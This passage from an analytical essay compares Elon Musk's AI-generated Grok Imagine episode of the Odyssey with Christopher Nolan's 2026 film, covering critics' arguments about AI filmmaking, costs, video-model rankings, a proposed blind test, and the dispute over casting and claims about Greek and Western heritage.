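Den of Geek made the broadest claim, that AI could never make a film like Nolan's. The article was published in July, three months before Episode 1, and the only footage it assesses is Heavy Pulp's short clip. It argues that art is interpretation, which requires someone willing to be wrong, so Nolan's departures from Homer are part of what makes his film art. It cites the critic Harold Bloom, who argued in *The Anxiety of Influence* (1973) that the best poets escape their predecessors' influence by misreading them. According to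 the article, an AI model can only repeat what others have made and feels nothing about Odysseus's longing for home, so its work is generic.

This argument leaves out the people using the software. The software feels nothing, but neither does a camera. Walker can interpret Homer, throw away a generic shot and ask for a stranger one. Bloom's poets also learned from existing work, and what mattered was what they did with it. The argument is stronger against video made with little direction, which may be why it seemed to fit the July clip, but it doesn't fit Walker's surreal Glumlot videos.

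### The case for AI films

Some viewers were more hopeful. One X user quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez saw a lot of room for growth and was confident it would come. In June, Musk predicted "watchable" AI films by the end of 2026 and "really good" ones a year later. A dull episode in October 2026 is a bad sign for the first prediction, since Ha struggled to get through seven minutes, but it can't refute the second.

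Wonder Studios' case is largely economic. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of the studio, collapsing production costs are turning filmmakers into "founders", who can presumably make and sell their work without a big company behind them. The big companies like the lower costs too. Osmonbekov reported in July that Netflix had told shareholders AI was used in about 300 of its titles in 2026 and halved the cost of visual effects on some scenes. Albert Cheng, who runs AI work at Amazon MGM, hopes to make five films for what the studio would normally spend on one. Most of this work adds AI to productions that still have actors and crews, so it doesn't show that AI can replace them, but many viewers have probably watched AI images without knowing it.

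Stephanie Ronan-Chlond gives a more personal defence of AI filmmaking in Goldsmiths' *Does a word generate a thousand pictures?*, a feature from the university's journalism course. She worked in television for 15 years before making short AI films in Manchester. She compares AI to a mathematician's calculator and thinks a human will always have to be involved. She most values being able to make a film without asking anyone's permission, because a small elite makes most films and television. When universities invited her to speak, some audiences were so angry that she could not show her work.

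The same feature quotes Josh Evoy, a young director in Toronto, who says that anyone who types a prompt and gets a result in 15 seconds is not a filmmaker. Few AI films of any length are made that way. Mendiboure, for example, worked for a long time on *Catacombs*. Evoy's other point, that a filmmaker brings people together, is harder to answer, because working alone is what Ronan-Chlond likes about AI.

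Goldsmiths also compares AI to earlier inventions that filmmakers resisted. According to the article, the Academy refused to nominate *Tron* (1982) for its visual effects because it thought computer imagery was cheating. Early hostility to AI may likewise prove wrong, but the comparison doesn't show that AI films will succeed, since people were right to mock some inventions, such as Smell-O-Vision.

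### Nolan's view

Nolan made his best-known remarks about AI in July while promoting the film, before Musk's pledge, so they are not a reply to the Grok version. On 14 July the French journalist Hugo Travers mentioned on his podcast that some people compare AI to the Trojan horse. Nolan replied that if so, the horse was "made of glass", according to Dawn's *Christopher Nolan says AI is a 'Trojan horse'* (2026). He thought everybody could see what is inside it, whereas the Trojans could not see the soldiers inside theirs.

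Nolan was less hostile to AI than the comparison makes him sound. He told Travers that technology will always bring great gifts, but that people should be sceptical of it and of its promoters' motives. Goldsmiths also quotes him as saying that scepticism is how "we'll get the best out of a new technology". In another July interview, with the news agency AFP, he said he expected AI to produce useful "imaging tools" for filmmakers, and called the idea that it would replace human creativity wholesale "a nonsense" (Oman Observer's *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan*). His view was similar three years earlier, when he was hopeful about AI in other people's films but did not plan to use it in his own, according to Okazawa (2023) in *Christopher Nolan "Optimistic" About the Future of AI in Filmmaking*.

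His boldest claim in 2026 was that he had never seen a technology that investors adopted so eagerly and the public rejected so thoroughly. He based this mostly on young people's reactions. TechSpot reported that he had his own four children in mind when he praised their generation's harsh and immediate judgment of "AI slop", a dismissive term for AI-made material that seems careless or worthless. He thinks young people spot it easily because it grew out of an online world they know well.

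Chatbots have attracted millions of users, as Oman Observer notes, so Nolan can't be right about AI as a whole. He may be right about AI video as entertainment, but four children and many rude comments are too little evidence to establish that. Scepticism about AI also helps Nolan sell tickets, just as enthusiasm for it helps Musk sell Grok. Paul Dergarabedian, a box-office analyst, told Osmonbekov that handcrafted films stand out when "a lot of people are punching in a prompt to create a movie".

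Other famous directors disagree about AI. Martin Scorsese has become an adviser to Black Forest Labs, which makes AI image and video models. He says its tools help him show his crew what he is picturing. Guillermo del Toro, the director of *Frankenstein*, says he would "rather die" than use generative AI.

### Two very different productions

A viewer who watches both versions of the *Odyssey* can easily say which is better, but the two productions have so little in common that it is much harder to tell how much of the difference is due to AI.

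| | Nolan's film | Episode 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Reported $250 million | Undisclosed |
| Time | 28 months from starting the script to release, including 91 days of filming | 94 days from Musk's pledge to release; start date unknown |
| People | Thousands of cast and crew | Dev Walker and an unknown number of people at Wonder Studios |
| Length | 173 minutes | A little over seven minutes |
| Script | By Nolan, from several English translations | Writer unknown |
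| Purpose | A cinema release that had to earn back its cost | A free video that opens a series and advertises Grok Imagine |
| Computer imagery | About 400 effects shots, plus digital work on the Cyclops | Apparently every shot |

Nolan's film cost far more than the Grok version even per minute. It cost about $1.4 million per minute, so seven minutes of it would cost about $10 million. Grok Imagine's current video model costs $15 per minute of high-definition output, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking of video generators. If Walker's team kept 15% of what it generated, the footage for Episode 1 would have cost about $700 at that price. Wages must have cost far more than that, but probably far less than $10 million.

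Critics who conclude from Episode 1 that AI can't make films are therefore ignoring other explanations. The long narration and the string of one-line speeches, which bothered Ha most, are problems of writing and editing that good actors would have struggled with too. If a person wrote the script, that person may be responsible for the dullest part of the episode. The robotic performances and odd skin are more likely to come from the software, though somebody still chose to keep those shots.

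DNEG did digital work on the monsters in Nolan's film, so the film's success is not evidence for working without computers. This work still differs from generating a scene from a prompt, because artists construct computer effects piece by piece, as Goldsmiths explains.

Episode 1 is still better evidence than a random bad clip from social media, because SpaceXAI released it to show what its product could do. The company worked with a specialist studio and did not have to publish in October, so it was presumably happy with the result. If this was the best the team could manage, Grok Imagine was probably not ready for a long dramatic film, but one tool at one time is far too little evidence for a conclusion about AI in general.

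The episode's admirers, by contrast, can overestimate the software. A ship that looks real for six seconds doesn't show that the same software can hold an audience's attention through a ten-minute conversation between Odysseus and Penelope.

### Other AI films and series

*Black Swan* director Darren Aronofsky had already tried something similar. In late January 2026, his AI studio, Primordial Soup, and *Time* magazine launched *On This Day… 1776*, a series of short videos about the American Revolution, with Google DeepMind as a partner. Each episode comes out on the 250th anniversary of the events it shows, and new ones were due weekly until the end of the year, according to PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* (2026).

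The makers have been much more open about their methods than SpaceXAI. TVBEurope's *Darren Aronofsky employs Google DeepMind to recreate the AI-merican Revolution* reported that artists created the pictures with several AI tools, members of the actors' union SAG provided the voices, and people edited the episodes, mixed the sound and adjusted the colour. The series also has an original score. Ben Bitonti, the president of Time Studios, called the series "artist-led" and said the aim was to expand what craft could do, not to replace it (Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026)).

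Many viewers hated Darren Aronofsky's AI series about the Revolutionary War. One YouTube commenter, quoted in eWEEK's *Darren Aronofsky Reimagines the Revolutionary War Through AI* (2026), wrote, "What a terrible time to have eyes." The Nightly's *Primordial Soup* called the series AI slop and treated Aronofsky's involvement as a betrayal. Only two episodes of the long series were out at the time.

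The comparison is useful because the series had professional voice actors and a filmmaker with a strong record in drama, both of which critics found lacking in Episode 1 (though Walker may have used professional voice actors too). The series still failed to win over its early audience, but YouTube labels the videos as "altered or synthetic content", so viewers knew what they were watching, and some may have disliked it for that reason alone.

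Ash Koosha directed another AI *Odyssey*, *Odysseus: The Fall*, for a company called Fountain O on a "mid-five figures" budget, according to Goldsmiths. If that means about $50,000, Nolan's film cost 5,000 times as much. Koosha handled the script, images and voices himself, using AI models in place of actors, sets and cameras. His tools included Kling, a Chinese video generator, and Google's image model Nano Banana, according to the newsletter Generative AI Art. The newsletter describes *Odysseus: The Fall* as a feature film and says it was released at almost the same time as Nolan's.

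Koosha made a feature-length AI version of the story at about the time Musk promised one, with far less money than Musk could have spent. This suggests that AI filmmakers can reach feature length, though it isn't evidence of quality. Koosha hopes audiences will watch both his film and Nolan's and compare them. Generative AI Art called the film a test of Nolan's claim that young people reject AI slop. It would be a weak test, because Fountain O planned to rent the film on its own website, where most customers will already be curious about AI.

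*Memory of Princess Mumbi* uses AI more sparingly. The director, Damien Hauser, made the backdrops with AI, then spent weeks rotoscoping (altering filmed footage frame by frame) to make them work. The documentary-maker Marc Isaacs used AI in *Synthetic Sincerity*, a film about a fictional university that trains AI on characters from his earlier work. He told Goldsmiths that interesting filmmakers would use AI "in a reflexive way", while others would make cheap versions of *The Lord of the Rings* or *The Odyssey*.

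Isaacs's joke contains a good point about what to ask of the software. In a film about what is real, a slightly false face can be part of the subject. Such a face is a mistake in *On This Day… 1776* and Episode 1, which are both meant to make viewers believe in people from the distant past.

### Where Grok Imagine stood among its rivals

Grok Imagine was a good video generator in the autumn of 2026, but not the best. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks video generators by showing evaluators two short clips with sound, made by different models from the same still picture. The evaluators choose the clip they prefer without knowing which model made it. In late October, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was ninth out of 23. MiniMax H3 was first, followed by Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Max and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, but the top seven were too close for their order to mean much.

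Grok ranked ninth, but it was not far behind MiniMax H3. The ranking uses Elo, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. MiniMax H3 had 1,140 points and Grok had 1,067. By the standard formula, evaluators would choose MiniMax's clip over Grok's about 60% of the time. Grok also ranked above well-known rivals, including Google's Veo 3.1.

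Grok Imagine had been slipping in the rankings, though. Version 1.0 ranked first when it came out early in the year, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, and version 1.5 ranked fourth in August on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The two rankings differ, so their scores can't be compared directly, but by October several newer models had clearly overtaken Grok Imagine.

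Grok may have been particularly weak at sound. In June, an older Grok model ranked fourth for text-to-video clips without sound but eleventh for those with sound (Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*). That would fit the complaints about stilted speech in Episode 1, if Grok Imagine generated the voices and the newer version had the same problem.

Some rival tools are also better suited to film. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 can make a sequence of shots, with the cuts between them, in a single pass, which helps keep characters and settings consistent (*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*). A team free to choose its tools might therefore have made a better episode, but SpaceXAI could hardly use a rival's tool to advertise Grok Imagine.

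### What a fair comparison would need

Artificial Analysis has evaluators compare clips that two AI models made from the same starting picture, without telling them which model made which. The method is sound, but every clip in the ranking comes from an AI model, and a clip lasting a few seconds can't show whether viewers care what happens next. A test of filmmaking would have to apply the same method to whole scenes and include some that people had shot with cameras.

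Every team should film the same script. The scene in which Penelope tests Odysseus by mentioning their bed would suit this because it needs only a few actors and depends on what they say and how they react. It would also expose weak performances, which a battle can hide. Ten minutes would be long enough to test whether a film can hold a viewer's attention.

The teams should also have the same budget, with wages included and the accounts published. A $10 million budget would test whether AI can match a well-funded production, while a $50,000 budget would test whether AI can give a director like Ronan-Chlond or Koosha more than they could get from a small crew and a borrowed hall. AI's supporters make their strongest claims about cheap films, so it is probably fairer to start with the smaller budget.

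The contest would need more than one team on each side, preferably five or more, to make the result less likely to depend on which side had the better director. The actors should be unknown, since anyone who recognised Matt Damon would know which version was filmed with a camera. A third group of films with AI pictures and human voices, as in *On This Day… 1776*, would help separate the effect of bad acting from that of bad images.

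Viewers would then watch one version of each kind in random order and say which they preferred. For a single pair of films, about 200 viewers would normally be enough to detect a 60–40 split. Viewers should rate realism separately from interest in the story, since Ha's review shows that a film can do reasonably well on realism and badly on story.

At the end, the viewers should guess which films were AI-made. If nearly all of them guess correctly, the test was not really blind, and their dislike of AI may have influenced their scores. That result would also be some evidence for Nolan's claim that young people recognise AI video very quickly, at least for the tools tested.

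## The claims about Greek and Western civilization

On 13 May 2026 Eric Metaxas, an American conservative author and radio host, wrote on X "as a lover of Western Civilization" and the son of a Greek immigrant to denounce Nolan's "sacrilege". To Vima's *Culture Wars Engulf Nolan's The Odyssey as Elon Musk Fuels Casting Backlash* reproduces the post. Metaxas thought more than a film was at stake. Commentators often attribute the same view to Musk, but the remarks reporters have quoted from him are narrower.

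### What Musk wrote and what he shared

Musk's strongest claim about Greek and Western civilization in his own posts was that the *Odyssey* is "a foundational work of European literature", made in the comparison with Shaka Zulu that Oligarch Watch quotes. He also accused Nolan of "desecrating Homer" and of showing "contempt for the Greek people", according to The New World's *Elon Musk objects to Lupita Nyong'o*. On 22 May he called Nolan "an anti-White racist", as Quillette's *Homeric Heresies* (2026) shows. Musk wrote as if Greeks, Europeans and white people were one group, and never explained why.

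The grander language comes mostly from people other than Musk. Oligarch Watch says he believes in a scheme to "destroy Western Civilization", but does not show a post in which he says so. Spitfire News says only that he shared posts making that claim. However, To Vima reported that he replied "True" to a user who called Nolan "racist against Greeks and their heritage". Musk has about 240 million followers and bears some responsibility for the claims he shares, even if he did not write them.

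It is unclear whether Musk himself wrote a much-quoted line about Nolan urinating on Homer's grave. Ellerton (2026), in *Too Much Diversity in The Odyssey*, and New Lines Magazine's *The Odyssey Wars* both attribute it to him, in slightly different words. Greek Reporter's *Musk Blasts Nolan's "Odyssey"* (14 May 2026) reports that he reposted a video of a dancing pastor with a caption to that effect. This account is probably right, because it is the earliest and most specific of the three.

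In his July pledge, Musk mentioned neither Greek heritage nor Western civilization. The idea that a Grok film would repair the damage is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one after months of posts about desecration. Salon concluded that Musk wanted "to appease right-wing cranks".

### The case for protecting a founding story

Victor Davis Hanson made a calmer case in *The Odyssey Hullabaloo*, published the week the film opened. He wrote that the Homeric epics began Western literature and that Greeks still revere the *Odyssey* as a symbol of their national experience. He thought Nolan could have found a part for at least one Greek actor.

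Hollywood already accepts that casting carries meaning, as the Academy's inclusion standards show. If appearing on screen matters to other groups, Greeks can fairly ask why they are missing from a Greek story. Chris Cotonou asked this in *The Guardian* on 3 June, according to Greek Reporter's *Christopher Nolan's Odyssey* (2026). iefimerida's *Greece Cries Foul as Nolan's 'Odyssey' Casts Zero Greek Actors* reported fury over the same question. Townhall (2026), a conservative American site, suggested that Hollywood overlooked Greeks because it counts them as white. New Lines is therefore wrong to trace the complaint mainly to Hanson, a few left-wingers and the Greek far right.

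Musk's charge of a double standard also has some merit. Quillette, which defends Nyong'o's casting, points out that Hollywood would not now cast a white actor as Mulan or the Indian hero Rama. Both are figures of legend, so the usual reply to Musk's Shaka comparison, that Shaka was real and Helen is a myth, doesn't explain the difference. A defender of the film could concede the double standard but argue that it is meant to correct a past imbalance, since white actors spent most of the 20th century playing characters of every race, including the people of the Bible.

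Matthew Yglesias, an American political writer, accepts much of the conservative premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *A diverse "Odyssey" is the triumph of Western civilization* (Yglesias, 2026), he explains that he had been planning an article in favour of reviving the idea of "Western civilization". He thinks it is useful for Americans to see themselves as heirs to a particular history, though he grants that the idea is partly arbitrary and false. But he argues that the heirs have to include Americans who aren't white. Quillette summarises his argument as one about belonging, in which Nyong'o's casting shows these Americans that they have an equal claim to the old stories.

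The two sides disagree about how people inherit Homer. If they inherit him by descent, he belongs to Greeks, and Musk, who was born in South Africa and is not Greek, has no better claim than Nyong'o. If they inherit him through culture and education, she can do so as easily as Musk can. Musk would have a claim that she lacks only if white people inherited Homer as a race.

### The charge of racism

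Critics had been calling the complaint racist since the spring, and after the pledge they applied the word to the planned film. Anna Lee's report in the art magazine Hyperallergic on 27 July makes the accusation in its headline, *Tell Us, O Muse, of Elon Musk's Racist AI Version of "The Odyssey"* (Lee, 2026). The Nightly's *Elon Musk's anti-Odyssey tantrum reaches delusional new heights* treated "historical accuracy" as code for white actors. The actor Colman Domingo did the same on television in August, joking that Musk meant "whiter than Christmas at Cracker Barrel", an American restaurant chain (Praise Charlotte's *Colman Domingo Roasts Elon Musk Over The Odyssey*).

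There was no film to judge in July or August, so the case rested on what Musk had posted. Oligarch Watch quotes him writing in January that "Whites are a rapidly dying minority", and says he endorsed a post calling for "white solidarity" the same month. It also cites a *Washington Post* count of about 850 posts referring to race that he shared over seven months. These posts, along with his praise for the mostly non-Greek cast of *Troy*, make race a much more likely motive than Greek heritage.

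The evidence of hostility to transgender people is just as direct. Elliot Page, a trans man, plays a Greek soldier in the film, and Ellerton reports that Musk reposted messages calling him a woman. Nothing in Homer bears on whether a trans man can play that part. In the same run of posts in May, Musk wrote that "the woke mind virus killed my son". He was referring to his estranged daughter Vivian Wilson, who is alive and is transgender.

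A bad motive doesn't make the argument about Greek actors wrong, and several people who care about that argument reject Musk's version. The Greek-Australian writer Dean Kalimniou sees "racial anxiety thinly disguised as concern for authenticity" in parts of the Greek diaspora's reaction, but he finds nothing absurd in wanting more Greeks in such films (Kalimniou, *Odious Odysseys*, 2026).

American conservatives disagreed among themselves too. Hanson thought Helen's part was too small for casting a Black actress to undermine the film, but that a Black Penelope might have been a distraction. A Washington Examiner writer who opposes diversity programmes objected to critics who called the casting "cultural genocide", and compared them to activists who used to complain about white women's earrings and hairstyles.

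### Retellings by other peoples

Ancient Greek and Roman authors disagreed with Homer. About three centuries after him, the Athenian playwright Euripides condemned the sack of Troy from the perspective of its captured women, and Virgil later told the story from the Trojan side. In *Who owns the Odyssey?*, Cunliffe (2026) uses both examples to show that Odysseus was never a simple hero.

Later versions come from much further away. New Lines opens by quoting *Omeros* (1990), by the St Lucian poet Derek Walcott, whose Helen is a Black woman on a Caribbean beach. In LitNet's *Nolan's Odyssey and the Xhosa tradition*, a South African writer says Helen brought to mind Thuthula, a woman whose abduction helped set two Xhosa chiefs at war. New Lines also argues that the Greek duty of hospitality survives better among Pashtuns and Persians than in the West.

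Nolan kept Homer's title, while Walcott wrote a new poem under a new one, and a sceptic could object on those grounds. Still, it is hard to find any harm to Homer's poem. Italie (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Emily Wilson's translation reached Amazon's top five after the film came out and led a wave of similar books.

### What Greeks said

In Greece, the small nationalist party Niki took up the complaint. It objected to the casting and the film's state subsidy, and said taxpayers were helping to impose "woke-type ideology" on Greek history. *Greece awaits Nolan's 'The Odyssey' with anticipation despite casting controversy* (Tongas and Gatopoulos, 2026) reports that the party cited Musk.

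The government rejected this. Culture Minister Lina Mendoni said it was not the state's job to tell a creator how to interpret a myth, and asked whether people were seriously discussing censoring Nolan. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis saw the film and congratulated the director, according to New Greek TV's *Greek PM congratulates Christopher Nolan on Odyssey adaptation of Homer's epic*. Both had reasons to be friendly, since the state had helped pay for the production and Mitsotakis was pleased that Nolan had filmed in Greece.

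Greek scholars who spoke to reporters were relaxed about foreign versions. Christos Tsagalis, who teaches ancient Greek literature in Thessaloniki, called Homer "shared culture". Evgenia Makrygianni of the University of Athens thinks the poem matters to modern Greeks because they too know war, exile and migration, but she expects each generation to read it differently. "Homer himself does not change – his readers do," she said in *Here's what Greeks think of Christopher Nolan's The Odyssey* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in Singapore's *The Straits Times*.

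Most of the Athenians interviewed for that report enjoyed the film. One man felt that Nyong'o's casting "strengthened the universality" of Homer's work, and a 17-year-old was proud that people still talk about the *Odyssey* thousands of years later. A 36-year-old woman thought Nolan had turned an epic into "a morality tale", which is close to what some classicists said.

It is unclear how many Greeks objected. Τσαϊλάρη (2026), in *«Οδύσσεια»*, an article for HuffPost Greece, says that the film split public opinion, whereas Tongas and Gatopoulos found that the casting dispute mattered little to people there. Interviews outside cinemas can't show how many objected, because they would have missed anyone boycotting the film, but they do show that Musk was not speaking for Greeks in general.

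### How Greece became the ancestor of the West

Historians accept that Homer greatly influenced European literature. The dispute is about the broader claim that a single civilization began in Greece, passed to Rome and then to western Europe, and now belongs to Europeans and their descendants overseas. The archaeologist Naoíse Mac Sweeney argues in *The West* (2023) that people put this story together much later for political purposes.

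Homer's poems draw a good deal from older cultures further east. Martin West's *The East Face of Helicon* (1997) collects hundreds of parallels with Near Eastern texts, including the Mesopotamian epic of Gilgamesh. The early Greeks also did not think of themselves as white. They explained differences between peoples by climate and surroundings, not by skin colour, according to the classicist Denise McCoskey, whom Oligarch Watch quotes.

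After Rome fell, western Europe mostly lost the ability to read Homer, but scribes in Byzantium, the Greek-speaking eastern half of the Roman Empire, kept copying the poems. In 14th-century Italy, the poet Petrarch owned a Greek manuscript of Homer that he could not read. Medieval rulers who wanted prestigious ancestors often claimed descent from the Trojans, whose city was in Asia, in what is now Turkey, because Virgil had made a Trojan the forefather of the Romans. In September 2023, Musk wondered on X whether exiles from Troy had started Rome, according to Reade (2025).

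Greece's later prestige owes much to philhellenism, an enthusiasm for ancient Greece that spread through Europe in the 18th and 19th centuries. Kalimniou says its followers admired a largely imaginary country of white marble and reason, and were disappointed by living Greeks, who were Orthodox villagers shaped by centuries of Byzantine and Ottoman history. Northern Europeans and English-speaking societies did not always regard Greek migrants as fully white. Migrants responded by pointing to Socrates and Homer, which helped them gain acceptance as Westerners. This history helps explain why a Hollywood *Odyssey* without Greeks might hurt, but it also makes equating "Greek" with "white" odd.

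People with very different politics have used the same ancestry. New Lines mentions British imperialists and American revolutionaries, and says Spartan helmets are now common at far-right marches in Europe. Tales of Times Forgotten's *What's the Problem with Elon Musk's Iliad Advice?* (2024) heard a right-wing signal when Musk recommended the *Iliad* in August 2024. That seems thin evidence by itself, since plenty of people recommend the *Iliad*. (Musk's link went to an audiobook of the *Odyssey*.)

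### Whether the objections are consistent

Someone who objects to Nyong'o because she is not Greek should object to Matt Damon as well. Musk is not consistent on this point, but Hanson mostly is, because he accepts actors playing other nationalities and asks only that some Greeks take part. Kalimniou noticed the same inconsistency among other critics, who had accepted blond, northern European actors as Greeks for decades and became angry when the actors were Black. According to Tongas and Gatopoulos, Greek audiences are used to foreigners in Greek roles and still love the Mexican-born Anthony Quinn as Zorba.

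Fox News reported complaints about the informal American English, and To Vima quotes a joke in *The Hollywood Reporter* that everybody sounded as if they came from Ohio. The complaints about armour came mainly from people interested in ancient history. None of Musk's widely quoted posts from May is about the language or the armour.

Kalimniou also finds it inconsistent that some Greek critics condemn Hollywood for appropriating Homer and then demand parts in the films. He would prefer Greeks to film Homer themselves, which they have rarely done. He considers Hollywood inconsistent too, because it casts Black actors in classical stories to show that it is inclusive but rarely gives Asian actors the same prominence.

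The Grok version does worse than Nolan's film on Greek participation. Nolan shot at the Palace of Nestor, Acrocorinth and other Greek sites, and the Greek subsidy supported local production. Episode 1's generated faces provide no acting jobs, and nobody has named a Greek who worked on the episode.

### Political readings of Episode 1

In his TechCrunch review, Anthony Ha joked that the characters at least had "a Musk-approved skin color", which became critics' best-known line about the episode's politics. Ellerton (2026) quotes it in *Elon Musk Unveils a De-Queered, Unwoke AI Version of The Odyssey* and reads the episode as a reply to Nolan's casting of Nyong'o and Page. The title's "Unwoke" fairly describes the film Musk's followers wanted, but "De-Queered" is harder to justify, because the seven-minute episode covers Odysseus's recruitment and voyage, and Page's character is not in Homer's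 poem.

Ellerton also reports that unnamed classical scholars found Corinthian helmets, muscled breastplates and ships like Roman galleys in the episode. Anonymous experts are weak evidence, but anyone can check the video for these specific mistakes. If the scholars are right, the soldiers in Episode 1 wear much the same kind of helmet as Nolan's, which dates from several centuries after the Trojan War.

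Walker's team may have got its all-white cast by asking for white characters, or by asking for ancient Greeks and accepting what the software produced, which would probably resemble the casts of older films. Either way, someone approved the cast for a company whose owner had spent months complaining about a Black Helen.

Ha's joke about the narrator also refers to older films. The narrator's British accent is an old Hollywood convention for the ancient world and has no connection to Greece, so a viewer who hoped the Grok version would avoid Hollywood's treatment of Homer still got part of it. Nolan told the Associated Press that he did not want to look back to "past Hollywood versions" of antiquity, and his film's American accents annoyed people partly because they departed from those versions.

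The makers have not said they were defending anything. The launch post, which Ellerton reproduces, does not mention Greece, the West, Nolan or the cast.
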